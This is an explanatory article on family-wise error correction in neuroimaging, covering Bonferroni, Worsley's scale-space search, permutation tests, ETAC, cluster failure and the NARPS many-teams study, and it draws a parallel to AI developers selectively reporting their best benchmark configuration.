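# Family-wise error correction and the selective reporting of AI evaluation configurations

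## The problem in both fields, and what family-wise error means

Family-wise error correction is a group of statistical methods that limit the chance of reporting even one false finding when a researcher runs many tests. Brain-imaging researchers rely on these methods because analysing a single scan means running tens of thousands of tests. AI developers have a similar problem on a smaller scale. They can score one model on one benchmark with many prompts and settings and then publish the best result, usually without correcting for the number of attempts.

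### A brain scan and a benchmark

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of the brain respond when a volunteer hears speech. A scanner records a signal linked to blood oxygen in each of many small boxes of tissue, called voxels. *Multi-Voxel Statistics*, a teaching handout for the brain-imaging software AFNI, gives the usual number as 20,000 to 100,000 per brain. For each voxel, software computes a statistic that measures how closely the signal follows the timing of the speech. The researcher then sets a threshold for that statistic and counts every voxel above it as active.

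The researcher usually smooths the image first, replacing the value at each voxel with a weighted average of that voxel and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, and the smoothing width is the curve's width at half its height, called the "full width at half maximum" or FWHM. Averaging suppresses random noise, but the best width depends on the size of the signal. According to *An Introduction to Smoothing*, a guide from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, a signal 10 mm wide shows up best after 10 mm of smoothing, while a signal a few millimetres across, deep in the thalamus, needs little or no smoothing. Often nobody knows the size beforehand. *Chapter 6* of Andy's Brain Book, an online tutorial, shows one scan smoothed at 4 mm and at 10 mm, and mentions a software default of 8 mm. So the researcher tries 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 mm, each of which would be defensible on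 its own, and reports only the 10 mm result because it shows the clearest patch of activity.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model beats a rival on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The developer has to write a prompt, the text that presents each item to the model and explains how to answer, and choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. If the items require action, such as fixing a bug in a large program, the model also needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A configuration is one complete set of these choices, together with the compute budget and the scoring rule.

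There is no standard configuration for running a benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four software libraries that run the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond and found three different default temperatures. The developer in this example tries 20 configurations and publishes the highest score.

Selective reporting doesn't require bad faith. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. It uses the term "prompt hacking" for reporting a single favourable prompt, and notes that a developer may simply have kept whichever prompt worked best during development. For most of the models in the study, the published score was higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would building a model for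 one particular prompt and honestly reporting the result with it, so the finding is only suggestive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that developers can try prompts and scoring rules on open benchmarks in private until a favourable score appears, so outsiders can rarely tell which happened.

### What a single test promises

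A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. For a voxel, the null hypothesis is that its signal is unrelated to the speech. For the benchmark, it is that the new model's true score is no higher than that of the comparator, the model it is supposed to beat.

The p-value measures how badly the data fit that statement. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 means that if there were no effect, a result at least this strong would turn up about three times in a hundred. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, a misreading that Wasserstein and Lazar single out.

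By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value falls below 0.05, a cut-off known as the significance level and written α. If the null hypothesis is true, this rule produces a false positive 5% of the time. That rate applies only if the researcher would have reported the test whatever its result, not if they looked at several results and picked one.

A sham clinical trial shows how easily this goes wrong. Bland (2004), in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, describes how Lee and colleagues took the records of 1,073 past heart patients and randomly split them into two "treatment" groups, although there was no treatment. Overall survival did not differ significantly between the groups, as one would expect. Lee and colleagues then divided the patients into six subgroups by the state of their hearts and found a significant difference among those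 with the worst prognosis. Anyone who believed in the treatment could easily have explained this difference by saying that it helps the sickest patients most.

### Families of tests

The first step in the remedy is to choose a family, which is the set of tests over which the researcher wants to control errors. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, writes the condition for controlling this rate as Pr(V > 0) ≤ α, where V is the unknown number of errors in the family. A family with one false positive counts the same as a family with fifty, because V is greater than zero in both.

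Choosing the family takes judgement, and a poor choice can make the correction meaningless. A sensible rule is to include every result that the researcher would have reported if it had come out best. For a scan analysed at one smoothing width, the family is all the voxels. For the researcher who tried five widths, it is all the voxels at all five, so a paper that corrects for 100,000 voxels but leaves out the four discarded widths has used too small a family. For the developer, it is all 20 comparisons with the rival model, including the 19 that go unreported.

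How fast does the error rate grow with the size of the family? Take K independent tests, each at level α, and suppose that every null hypothesis is true. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all K avoid one is (1 − α)^K. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^K

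At α = 0.05 the formula gives these values:

| Number of independent tests (K) | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

The sham trial, with six subgroups, had roughly a one in four chance of producing a false positive. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a short note in the *British Medical Journal*, points out that with 20 tests a false positive is more likely than not, and that the expected number is exactly one.

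Brain images are far beyond that range. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* calculates that if 100,000 voxels have no real activity, about 5,000 of them will look active at the 0.05 level. Early studies used a stricter cut-off of 0.001 per voxel, which would still let through up to 100 false positives, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*.

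The 64% figure assumes independent tests, but the developer's 20 configurations are not independent. They run the same model on the same items, so a batch of items that happens to suit the model will tend to raise all 20 scores together. This positive correlation makes false positives tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. If the 20 configurations always gave identical answers, they would amount to a single test, and the family-wise error rate would be 5%. The true rate is between 5% and 64%, and working it out requires the item-by-item results of every configuration, including the discarded ones.

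### The Bonferroni rule

The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. To hold the family-wise error rate at 5% across 20 tests, the researcher calls a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Multiplying each p-value by 20 and comparing it with 0.05 is equivalent. The rule is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015) credits Olive Jean Dunn with the correction.

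The proof does not assume that the tests are independent. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With K tests at level α/K, that sum is at most K × α/K = α. If two false positives tend to occur together, the sum counts the overlap twice, so it overestimates the probability of at least one false positive. The bound also holds however many of the null hypotheses are true, because real effects only reduce the number of tests that can produce a false positive.

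The double counting also makes the rule too strict when tests are correlated. If the 20 tests are independent, Bonferroni gives an actual error rate of 4.9%, close to the 5% target. If they are perfectly correlated, the rate is 0.25%, twenty times stricter than the researcher intended. MRC CBU's *Thresholding with Random Field Theory* shows this with an artificial image of 16,384 random numbers. Bonferroni sets the threshold at 4.52 standard deviations, which is right if the numbers are independent. The guide then divides the image into squares of 64 pixels and replaces each pixel with the rescaled average of its square. The 16,384 pixels now hold only 256 independent values, so a threshold of 3.55 would be enough. A researcher who still corrected for 16,384 values would keep the threshold at 4.52 and miss real signals between the two thresholds.

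Smoothing a brain image has much the same effect as averaging those squares, which is why imaging researchers turned to methods that account for the correlation, such as random field theory. A developer who applies Bonferroni needs a larger margin over the comparator. In a one-sided test with normally distributed error, a single comparison passes at the 0.05 level if the margin is at least 1.64 standard errors. With 20 configurations, the margin must be at least 2.81 standard errors, about 1.7 times as large. A modest but real improvement on a small benchmark could easily fail, and the more closely the configurations agree, the more of that strictness is unnecessary.

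### Three kinds of harm

Picking the best of many results can mislead readers through a false claim of an effect, an inflated estimate, or an unfair comparison. These problems often occur together, but fixing one does not necessarily fix the others.

In the sham trial, the search produced a false claim of an effect. Family-wise correction was designed to prevent such claims, and there is some evidence that correcting for selection would prevent many of them. Benjamini describes a reanalysis of the psychology papers that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate. A correction more lenient than the family-wise kind made 22 significant main results non-significant, and 21 of those had failed to replicate, so the correction would have removed one sound result.

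An estimate can be inflated even when the claim is true. Suppose the comparator scores 70% and the new model's true score is 72% under every configuration. Twenty runs will scatter around 72%, and the highest might be 75%. Publishing that score would not produce a false positive, because the new model is better, but it would report a five-point advantage when the real one is two points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and its size depends on how many configurations the developer tried and how noisy the scores are.

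Correcting a significance test for multiple comparisons does not change the estimated size of the effect. Benjamini gives the example of a study that searched some 400,000 genetic variants for links with diabetes and listed the top 11. All 11 passed a properly corrected threshold, but the study reported the size of each effect with an ordinary confidence interval, which did not account for the search. Benjamini expects those effects to shrink substantially on replication. Family-wise methods can widen the intervals to account for the search, which is a real improvement, but they leave the estimates themselves unchanged. Passing a strict test is also not evidence of a large effect, because any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, as Wasserstein and Lazar note.

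An unfair comparison results from unequal tuning rather than chance. The developer tuned the new model over 20 configurations and ran the comparator once, on its default settings. Both scores may be accurate, and the gap between them may reappear on fresh items, but part of it reflects the extra tuning, and that part can be large. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Correcting the p-value does not reveal this problem, because the tuned model does outscore the untuned one and the null hypothesis is therefore false. Readers are misled when they assume that both models were tuned equally. The brain scan example has no close parallel, since the researcher compares one brain's activity with and without speech, and there is no competing system to tune.

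Brain imaging already has an established convention for dealing with the first of these harms. *Controlling the familywise error rate in functional neuroimaging* (2003) describes the family-wise rate as the standard measure of false positives in multiple testing. AI evaluation has no comparable convention. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Part of the reason may be that AI evaluations involve fewer comparisons. Benjamini observes that scientists attend to selection when there are thousands of possible findings and ignore it when there are dozens or hundreds, and 20 configurations look harmless beside 100,000 voxels. If AI developers adopted the imaging correction, for which benchmark claims would its 5% guarantee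 hold, and how much of the inflation and unfairness would remain?

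## How brain imaging corrects for searching over smoothing widths and thresholds

In the mid-1990s, statisticians worked out how researchers could openly search a whole range of smoothing widths, report the strongest result and still keep the chance of any false positive at 5%. They developed the method for positron emission tomography (PET), which maps blood flow in the brain with a radioactive tracer, but it also works for functional MRI, the blood-oxygen scans in the earlier example. Later methods extended the idea to searching over thresholds.

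### What the wrong width costs

The best smoothing width is the width of the signal, a rule known as the matched filter theorem. Worsley, Marrett and colleagues (1996), in *Searching Scale Space for Activation in PET Images*, worked out how much a researcher loses by missing that width. In their model the signal is a bell-shaped bump of width s in three dimensions, and the researcher smooths the image to a width w. Relative to the best choice, w = s, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to

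(2sw / (s² + w²))^(3/2)

A filter twice or half as wide as the signal gives 0.72 of the maximum signal-to-noise ratio. Because that ratio grows with the square root of the number of volunteers, the 28% loss is equivalent to discarding almost half of them. The width s also has to allow for differences between people, because the same region sits in slightly different places in different brains and averaging the scans widens the signal.

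PET researchers at the time usually smoothed to 20 mm, which Worsley and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. By the formula above, a signal 6.8 mm wide keeps less than half its signal-to-noise ratio after 20 mm of smoothing.

### Searching position and width together

In 1994, Poline and Mazoyer proposed searching for the smoothing width instead of guessing it. They treated width as a fourth dimension alongside the three of space, and looked for the highest peak in the four-dimensional image. The width at that peak estimates the size of the active region. They recognised that this search needs a higher threshold than a search at any single width, but they had no way to calculate that threshold.

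Worsley and colleagues supplied the calculation. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with the statistical image at the scanner's own resolution, 6.8 mm, scaled so that the noise at every voxel has a standard deviation of 1.
2. Smooth that image to 12 further widths, up to 34 mm. Each width is about 14% larger than the one before: 6.8, 7.8, 8.9, 10.2 and so on.
3. Rescale each smoothed image so that its noise again has a standard deviation of 1. Smoothing shrinks the noise, and without this step values from different widths would not be comparable.
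4. Find M, the largest value at any voxel in any of the 13 images.
5. Calculate how often noise alone would produce a maximum as large as M.

The correction is based on the largest value in the whole search. If any result is a false positive, the largest value must have passed the threshold. So a threshold that the largest value passes only 5% of the time when there is no real activity keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, without anyone having to count the tests.

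Nobody knows an exact formula for the distribution of M, so Worsley and colleagues approximated it with a quantity from geometry, the Euler characteristic. For the parts of the image above some threshold t, the Euler characteristic is the number of separate blobs minus the number of holes in them. As t rises, the holes disappear and the blobs shrink until, near the top, at most one blob remains. The Euler characteristic then equals 1 if M is at least t and 0 otherwise, so its average over many noise images is close to the probability that M reaches t. Statisticians can calculate that average exactly for smooth random noise.

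The resulting formula has one term for each number of spatial dimensions:

P(M ≥ t) ≈ R₀ρ₀(t) + R₁ρ₁(t) + R₂ρ₂(t) + R₃ρ₃(t)

The R terms describe the size and shape of the search region, and the ρ terms give the expected Euler characteristic per unit of size. Size is measured in resels (resolution elements). A resel is a cube of tissue whose sides equal the smoothing width, so R₃ is the region's volume divided by the width cubed. *A Unified Statistical Approach for Determining Significant Signals in Location and Scale* (Worsley, Marrett and colleagues, 1995) defines R₂ as half the surface area divided by the width squared, R₁ as twice the average diameter divided by the width, and R₀ as 1 for a solid region without holes.

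For a search over widths, all four counts use the narrowest width. The whole-brain region in the 1996 study had a volume of 1,227 cubic centimetres, which gives R₃ = 3,903, R₂ = 926, R₁ = 60 and R₀ = 1. The volume term contributes about nine tenths of the total near the 5% threshold. Its ρ is

ρ₃(t) = [(4 ln 2)^(3/2) / (2π)²] × [((1 + u³)/2)(t² − 1) + √(3/4π) × ((1 − u³)/3)(t³ − t)] × e^(−t²/2)

where u is the narrowest width divided by the widest, here 6.8/34 = 0.2. If the researcher uses a single width, u equals 1, the part containing t³ drops out, and the formula becomes the standard one for an ordinary three-dimensional search. That extra part is the price of moving between widths. It depends on the range and not on how many widths the researcher samples within it.

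Setting the whole expression equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives a critical value of 5.04. Any peak above 5.04 standard deviations, at any position and any of the 13 widths, is significant at the corrected 5% level.

### The pain experiment

Worsley and colleagues tried the method on scans of nine volunteers. The experimenters had scanned each volunteer twice with a heated device on the left forearm at a warm 34°C, and twice with it at a painfully hot 48°C.

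The two warm scans differed only by noise, so subtracting one from the other gives a null dataset. Its maximum over all positions and widths was 4.45, below the threshold of 5.04 for that search (P = 0.43). For a brain region of this size, the threshold at a fixed width of 20 mm is 4.23. A researcher who searched all 13 widths but applied the 20 mm threshold would have reported a false positive.

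One null dataset is weak evidence, though. A correct 5% threshold gives a false positive in only one in 20 experiments on pure noise, so a far too lenient threshold could easily have passed this check. The figure of 0.43 is also rough, because the approximation is satisfactory only when P is below about 0.2. At lower thresholds the formula gives the expected number of false peaks, which can exceed 1. For example, the 1995 paper lists a "P" of 1.96 for one weak peak.

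The comparison between hot and warm produced a maximum of 6.56 at a width of 22.7 mm, with P below 0.0001. At the 5% level, the search confirmed three of the four peaks that the original 20 mm analysis had found and added none. Worsley and colleagues report that the search also picked up small active regions that the original analysis had missed, presumably by smoothing them away, but their corrected P values for the two small regions are 0.08 and 0.14. The fourth peak went from P = 0.007 to 0.08, probably because the original analysis had smoothed less in the vertical direction, which suited that peak better.

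### The price of the search

Compared with a fixed width of 20 mm, the search raises the threshold by about 0.8, from 4.23 to 5.04. Worsley and colleagues equate this with losing about 30% of the volunteers, which follows from the square-root rule because (4.23/5.04)² is about 0.70. Compared with a fixed width of 6.8 mm, the search raises the threshold by only 0.06, which is equivalent to losing 2.5% of the volunteers.

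The two increases in the threshold differ so much because a finer image contains more nearly independent values. At 20 mm the brain region holds about 153 resels, and at 6.8 mm it holds 3,903. A researcher who looks only at the 6.8 mm image already needs a threshold close to 5. The 12 wider images add little because they are averages of the 6.8 mm image. With the threshold at 5.04, the formula for a single width gives a 3.6% chance of a false positive at 6.8 mm and only 0.16% at 20 mm. Looking at fine detail therefore accounts for most of the 0.8 increase, and trying 13 widths adds very little.

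Whether searching over smoothing widths is better than fixing one in advance depends on how well the researcher can guess the signal's width. Combining the thresholds with the matched filter formula suggests that a fixed 20 mm width works better if the true signal is between roughly 12 and 33 mm wide, and that the search works better outside that range.

An equal Bonferroni split would instead test each of the 13 widths at 0.38%. Solving the single-width formula at that level gives thresholds of 5.50 at 6.8 mm, 4.85 at 20 mm and 4.52 at 34 mm. The table compares the two approaches with testing a single width chosen in advance.

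| Width | Rise in threshold, joint search | Rise in threshold, equal split | Volunteers lost, joint search | Volunteers lost, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 mm | 0.06 | 0.53 | 2.5% | 18% |
| 20 mm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 30% | 24% |
| 34 mm | 1.2 | 0.7 | 42% | 28% |

The equal split sets a much higher threshold than Worsley's method for small signals and a somewhat lower one for large signals. Worsley's method applies one threshold at every width, so the narrow widths use up most of the 5%, whereas the split reserves an equal share for each width. But the split wastes part of every share because it ignores how similar neighbouring widths are. Its thresholds also rise when the same range is sampled more finely. Using 25 widths instead of 13 would raise the split threshold at 6.8 mm to about 5.6, although the extra images contain almost no new information, while Worsley's joint threshold would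 stay at 5.04.

### Replacing the formula with shuffled data

The Euler characteristic formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, with the same variance and smoothness everywhere in the brain. Worsley and colleagues argue that modest departures from these assumptions do little harm, but their own PET data did not quite have the assumed pattern of correlation, and they had to estimate the rescaling in step 3 from the data. They also could not properly extend the theory to images in which each voxel has its own estimate of the noise, as is normal in functional MRI.

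Researchers can avoid most of this by using a computer to generate the null distribution from the data. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) explains the approach for imaging researchers, following earlier work by Holmes and colleagues in 1996. Suppose 12 volunteers each contribute one image showing the difference between hearing speech and hearing silence. If speech has no effect, each volunteer's difference image could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researcher can therefore flip the signs of some volunteers' images and recalculate the statistic at every voxel to get an image as likely as the real one under the null hypothesis. With 12 volunteers, there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to assign the signs.

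For each assignment, the researcher records only the largest value in the image. The 4,096 maxima form the null distribution, and the corrected threshold is the value that no more than 5% of them exceed. A voxel's corrected p-value is the proportion of maxima at least as large as its value in the real image. When there are too many possible assignments to test them all, a random sample of several thousand is enough. When a study compares two groups, the researcher shuffles the group labels instead of flipping signs.

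The procedure needs no separate adjustment for the correlation between voxels. It flips or shuffles each image as a whole, and as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* notes, this preserves the dependence between locations, however complicated. The resulting threshold can be much less strict than Bonferroni's. The documentation for AFNI's *3dttest++*, a program for comparing groups of scans, describes an analysis of 43,000 voxels in which the maximum-based threshold corresponded to a p-value of about 0.000007 per voxel, against 0.0000012 for Bonferroni. Bonferroni would give the same threshold for roughly 7,000 independent voxels.

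To extend the method to smoothing widths, the researcher repeats the analysis at every width for each assignment of signs and records the largest value across all the widths. The method does not require voxels, and benchmark items could take the place of volunteers.

The statistics from different settings need a common scale, or the setting with the largest typical values will dominate the maximum. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes one solution, converting every statistic to a p-value and recording the smallest p-value instead of the largest statistic. However, p-values from shuffling come in steps. With 1,000 shuffles, none can be smaller than 0.001, so many voxels can tie for the minimum and the correction loses sensitivity.

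The method still assumes that flipping or shuffling the data would not change its distribution if there were no effect. Sign-flipping, for example, requires noise that is symmetric around zero, so a few volunteers with extreme values in one direction can make its results unreliable.

### Searching over cluster-forming thresholds

Researchers also vary settings other than smoothing width. Many test clusters instead of single voxels, because a true response usually covers a group of neighbouring voxels. They first apply a fairly lenient cut-off, called the cluster-forming threshold, to each voxel. They then test whether any group of neighbouring voxels that pass is larger than noise would produce.

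The two cut-offs trade off against each other. An example in AFNI's *Outline of Dual Thresholding plus ETAC* comes from 10,000 or more simulated noise images. For each cluster-forming threshold, the software finds the cluster size that noise exceeds in only 5% of images:

| Cluster-forming threshold (p-value per voxel) | Cluster size needed (voxels) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57 |
| 0.001 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 8 |

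Each row is a valid 5% test if the researcher chose it beforehand. A lenient threshold favours broad, weak responses, and a strict one favours small, intense responses. *Threshold-free cluster enhancement* (2009) points out that the choice of threshold is arbitrary but can have a large impact on the results. A researcher who tries all three rows and keeps the best has a false-positive rate above 5%, for the same reason as one who tries several widths. Worsley and colleagues suggested a search over thresholds similar to their search over widths, but left it for future work.

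Robert Cox, who leads the development of AFNI, built such a search two decades later. He was responding to a 2016 study in which Eklund and colleagues found that standard cluster methods produced far too many false positives on real scans. *Equitable Thresholding And Clustering (ETAC) in AFNI* (Cox, 2017) describes his method. The researcher lists several cluster-forming thresholds and several smoothing widths, and every combination of the two becomes a sub-test. ETAC sets a cluster size for each sub-test so that all of them have the same individual false-positive rate, α₀. It accepts any voxel that survives at least one sub-test.

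Setting α₀ to 5% would make the combined rate too high. The software therefore keeps lowering α₀, which makes every sub-test stricter, until the combined rate measured on randomised data is 5%.

In *Equitable Thresholding and Clustering*, Cox considers an example with four thresholds and rejects dividing 5% by the number of sub-tests as very conservative, because the sub-tests overlap so heavily. With ten thresholds and three widths there are 30 sub-tests, so the division would leave only 0.17% for each. The right α₀ lies between 0.17% and 5%, and simulation can find it.

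To measure the overlap, ETAC has to run every sub-test on the same randomised data, so AFNI reuses one set of random sign flips and shuffles for all the smoothing widths. If it generated new random data for each width, it could calculate each sub-test's false-positive rate but not how often two sub-tests give false positives together.

ETAC also handles widths differently from Worsley's method. It gives each sub-test the same false-positive rate, so the fine-grained images don't use up most of the 5%. The equal split in the earlier table does this too, but it wastes part of the 5%.

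### How well ETAC holds its 5%

In *Equitable Thresholding And Clustering (ETAC)* (2017), Cox checked the method on scans of people resting with no task. The software analysed the scans as if the volunteers had been following a schedule of stimuli, so any "activation" it found was a false positive. The checks used five thresholds, four smoothing widths and four imaginary schedules, two with blocks of stimulation and two with brief events, with 1,000 simulated studies for each schedule. Cox describes the false-positive rate as reasonably controlled at 5%. Further checks used target rates between 2% and 9%, and by 2019 AFNI's versions of these checks used ten thresholds and three widths.

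This is much stronger evidence than a single null dataset, but it has limits. With 1,000 simulations, chance alone moves an estimated rate of 5% up or down by about 1.4 percentage points, so the checks could detect a true rate of 10% but not 6%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because the simulated studies drew repeatedly on the same 198 people, and Cox found that this reuse made some test results vary more than independent samples would. Resting scans may not perfectly represent the noise during a task, although Cox considers real scans more reasonable than artificial ones.

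The search seems to reduce sensitivity only slightly, if at all. Cox compared ETAC with a single threshold by repeatedly drawing 20 people from a study of 81 and counting how often each method detected the activity seen in the full group. According to AFNI, ETAC loses little power and may gain some. The comparison used one task from one study, so the result may not hold for other tasks or studies, especially those with very small active regions.

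### Removing the choice of threshold

Two other methods avoid a list of thresholds altogether. Smith and Nichols, in *Threshold-Free Cluster Enhancement*, replace the value at each voxel with a score that combines its own height and the support from its neighbours at every threshold. To score a voxel, the software raises a threshold h from zero to the voxel's own value. At each step it measures the extent e(h) of the cluster that contains the voxel, and adds up the results:

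score = ∫ e(h)^0.5 × h² dh

A voxel gets a high score if it is very intense, belongs to a broad cluster, or is moderately strong on both counts. The researcher then applies the permutation method to the scores, recording the largest score in each shuffled image.

This turns a search over many thresholds into one statistic, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold or make an extra correction for that choice. But the exponents 0.5 and 2 are also settings. They are harmless as long as everyone uses the standard values, but a researcher who tried several pairs and kept the best would recreate the original problem. The smoothing width also remains a free choice.

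All-resolutions inference, which Rosenblatt, Goeman and colleagues brought to brain imaging in 2018, lets the researcher choose the threshold after seeing the data. Ordinary cluster tests support only the conclusion that a cluster contains some activity somewhere. All-resolutions inference instead gives a minimum number of active voxels for any set of voxels the researcher chooses. With 95% confidence, the minimums for all possible sets are correct simultaneously.

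Suppose an analysis shows with 95% confidence that at least 200 of the 500 voxels in a cluster are active. To get a more precise result, the researcher raises the threshold and finds a smaller cluster of 150 voxels, at least 120 of them active. The same 95% confidence covers both statements jointly, along with the statement for any other cluster the researcher might choose next.

The method does this by testing sets of voxels, starting with a test due to the statistician R. J. Simes. For a set of k voxels, the p-values are sorted from smallest to largest, and the test concludes that the set contains some activity if, for any position i, the i-th p-value is at most i × 0.05/k. All-resolutions inference accepts that conclusion only if every larger set containing those voxels also passes the test. It can therefore wrongly declare an inactive set active only if the test is wrong about the set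 of all inactive voxels in the brain, which happens at most 5% of the time. To find the minimum number of active voxels in a cluster, the software finds the largest group of voxels within it that the method does not declare active and subtracts that group's size from the cluster's.

The Simes test is valid when p-values are independent or have many kinds of positive correlation, an assumption researchers generally consider reasonable for smoothed brain images. However, the freedom to search applies only within one statistical image. Changing the smoothing width produces a new set of p-values, and the 95% confidence level does not account for picking the better of two such sets.

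### Conditions for a valid correction

These methods work because the imaging researcher can meet their requirement to fix the list of settings before the results are known. The list can be long and include poor choices, but it must contain every setting the researcher might report. If five widths show nothing and the researcher then adds a sixth, a correction for five no longer keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Even a correction for six falls short if the researcher would have gone on to a seventh. All-resolutions inference lets the researcher choose thresholds after seeing the results, but only because its family already contains every set of voxels, including any that a later choice could pick out.

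The correction also requires all the settings to be applied to one dataset. Worsley's 13 images come from the same scans, so their results overlap and trying more widths needs only a small extra correction. Correcting for widths does not account for a researcher who scans new volunteers after each disappointing result.

The settings also need a shared null hypothesis. For searches over width and threshold, the hypothesis is that the task has no effect anywhere in the brain. If so, a single flip of the signs produces valid null data for every setting at once. The null checks on ETAC test this case. They are less informative about a brain with real activity in one place, where heavy smoothing can spread the signal into neighbouring tissue that did not respond.

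Finally, the correction requires calculating how the results from all the settings vary together. Worsley and colleagues could use a formula because the mathematics of smoothing is simple. With the permutation method, the researcher must rerun every setting on thousands of shuffled datasets. This is practical when software can change the setting automatically, as it can with a width or a threshold. It is much harder when the choice involves hours of computing, and close to impossible when a person made the choice by eye.

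## What that correction leaves out when whole pipelines vary

Smoothing width and cluster-forming threshold are just two of the settings in a pipeline, the full chain of steps from raw scans to reported result. A researcher also picks a software package, corrects for head movement, aligns every brain to a common template and models how blood flow follows the task. A correction for widths and thresholds doesn't account for the other choices. It also depends on a model of the noise, which researchers found in 2016 was wrong for the most widely used kind of test.

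### Cluster tests that missed their 5% target

In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson ran about 3 million group analyses on scans of resting people, the same kind of null data that Cox later used to check ETAC. Their 2015 paper, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, describes the design of an earlier, smaller run. They tested 128 combinations of dataset, imaginary stimulus schedule, smoothing width, sample size and type of comparison. For each combination, they drew 1,000 random groups of volunteers, analysed them in the three main software packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI), and counted the analyses that found any effect.

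Tests of single voxels stayed at or below the 5% target, but cluster tests had false-positive rates of "up to 70%", according to the 2016 paper (quoted in Reimers, 2016, *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*). The rates were highest at the lenient cluster-forming threshold of 0.01, which was FSL's default at the time. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols puts the error rate at that threshold at 50% or more in the bad cases. At a threshold of 0.001, error rates were much lower but still almost always exceeded 5%.

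The main cause was a wrong assumption about how the noise is correlated across space. The required cluster size depends on how strongly the noise at one voxel resembles the noise some distance away. The standard methods assumed that this correlation falls off along a bell curve. In real scans it has a much longer tail, so noise forms bigger clumps than the bell curve predicts, and the required cluster size comes out too small. The problem is worst at lenient thresholds because they produce large clusters, whose size depends on correlation over long distances. The methods also wrongly assumed that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain.

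Requiring stronger evidence does not correct p-values of this kind. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, ran 18,000 further null analyses in FSL at three target error rates. Lowering the target from 5% to 2.5% should have halved the number of false positives, but 88% of them remained. At a 1% target, 69% remained instead of 20%. A researcher who applied Bonferroni to several such pipelines would be dividing up a 5% error rate that the pipelines do not achieve.

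Cox and colleagues replied in 2017 that the 70% figure was the worst of a great many cases and exaggerated the problem. But they accepted that the bell curve was wrong. They replaced it in AFNI with a long-tailed function and added thresholds based on sign flips and shuffles, which need no assumption about the shape of the correlation. When Eklund and colleagues retested AFNI with the long-tailed function, it still gave too many false positives on scans from Beijing, even at the stricter threshold of 0.001. The function still treats the noise as equally smooth everywhere.

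Permutation did better, keeping the error rate at 5% in comparisons between two groups. It sometimes failed when flipping signs within a single group, apparently because breathing and heartbeat left similar traces in many volunteers' scans. Eklund and colleagues brought the rate down to 5% by cleaning the scans with noise-removal software and using two-sided tests, though for scans from Oulu they also had to retrain the software. The accuracy of the correction therefore depended on an earlier step in the pipeline. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about the formula-based tests, whose results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the images.

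The 2016 paper's wording seemed to implicate all 40,000 or so fMRI studies, and its authors corrected it. Nichols roughly estimated on the NISOx blog that 3,500 papers used cluster tests with the lenient threshold, while 13,000 used no correction for multiple tests. A better test would probably still detect the strong effects in those papers but might not detect the weak ones.

Even a perfectly repaired test covers only the analysis that the researcher enters into it. *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, a recent study, used AFNI's long-tailed function with a threshold of 0.001, then added an analysis at 0.01 that it labels post hoc. Each analysis had its own 5% cluster-level correction, but keeping the error rate across both at 5% would have required a joint method such as ETAC.

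### Seventy teams and one dataset

The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS) measured how much results change when every part of the pipeline can vary. *fMRI data of mixed gambles from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019) describes the gambling task that produced the study's data. Volunteers in a scanner saw gambles, each with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another, and had four seconds to accept or reject each one. The researchers scanned 119 people and kept the data from 108, half of whom saw gambles with a wider range of possible gains.

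Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave these scans to 70 teams, all but one of which had published fMRI research. Every team received the same nine hypotheses, fixed in advance, each about how activity in a particular brain region related to a feature of the task. The teams had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to each hypothesis, using their laboratory's usual analysis. Each answer had to rest on a result corrected across the whole brain.

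No two teams chose the same pipeline. On one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. On three others only 6% did, and on the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. Across all nine hypotheses, an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where 0% would be complete agreement and 50% an even split.

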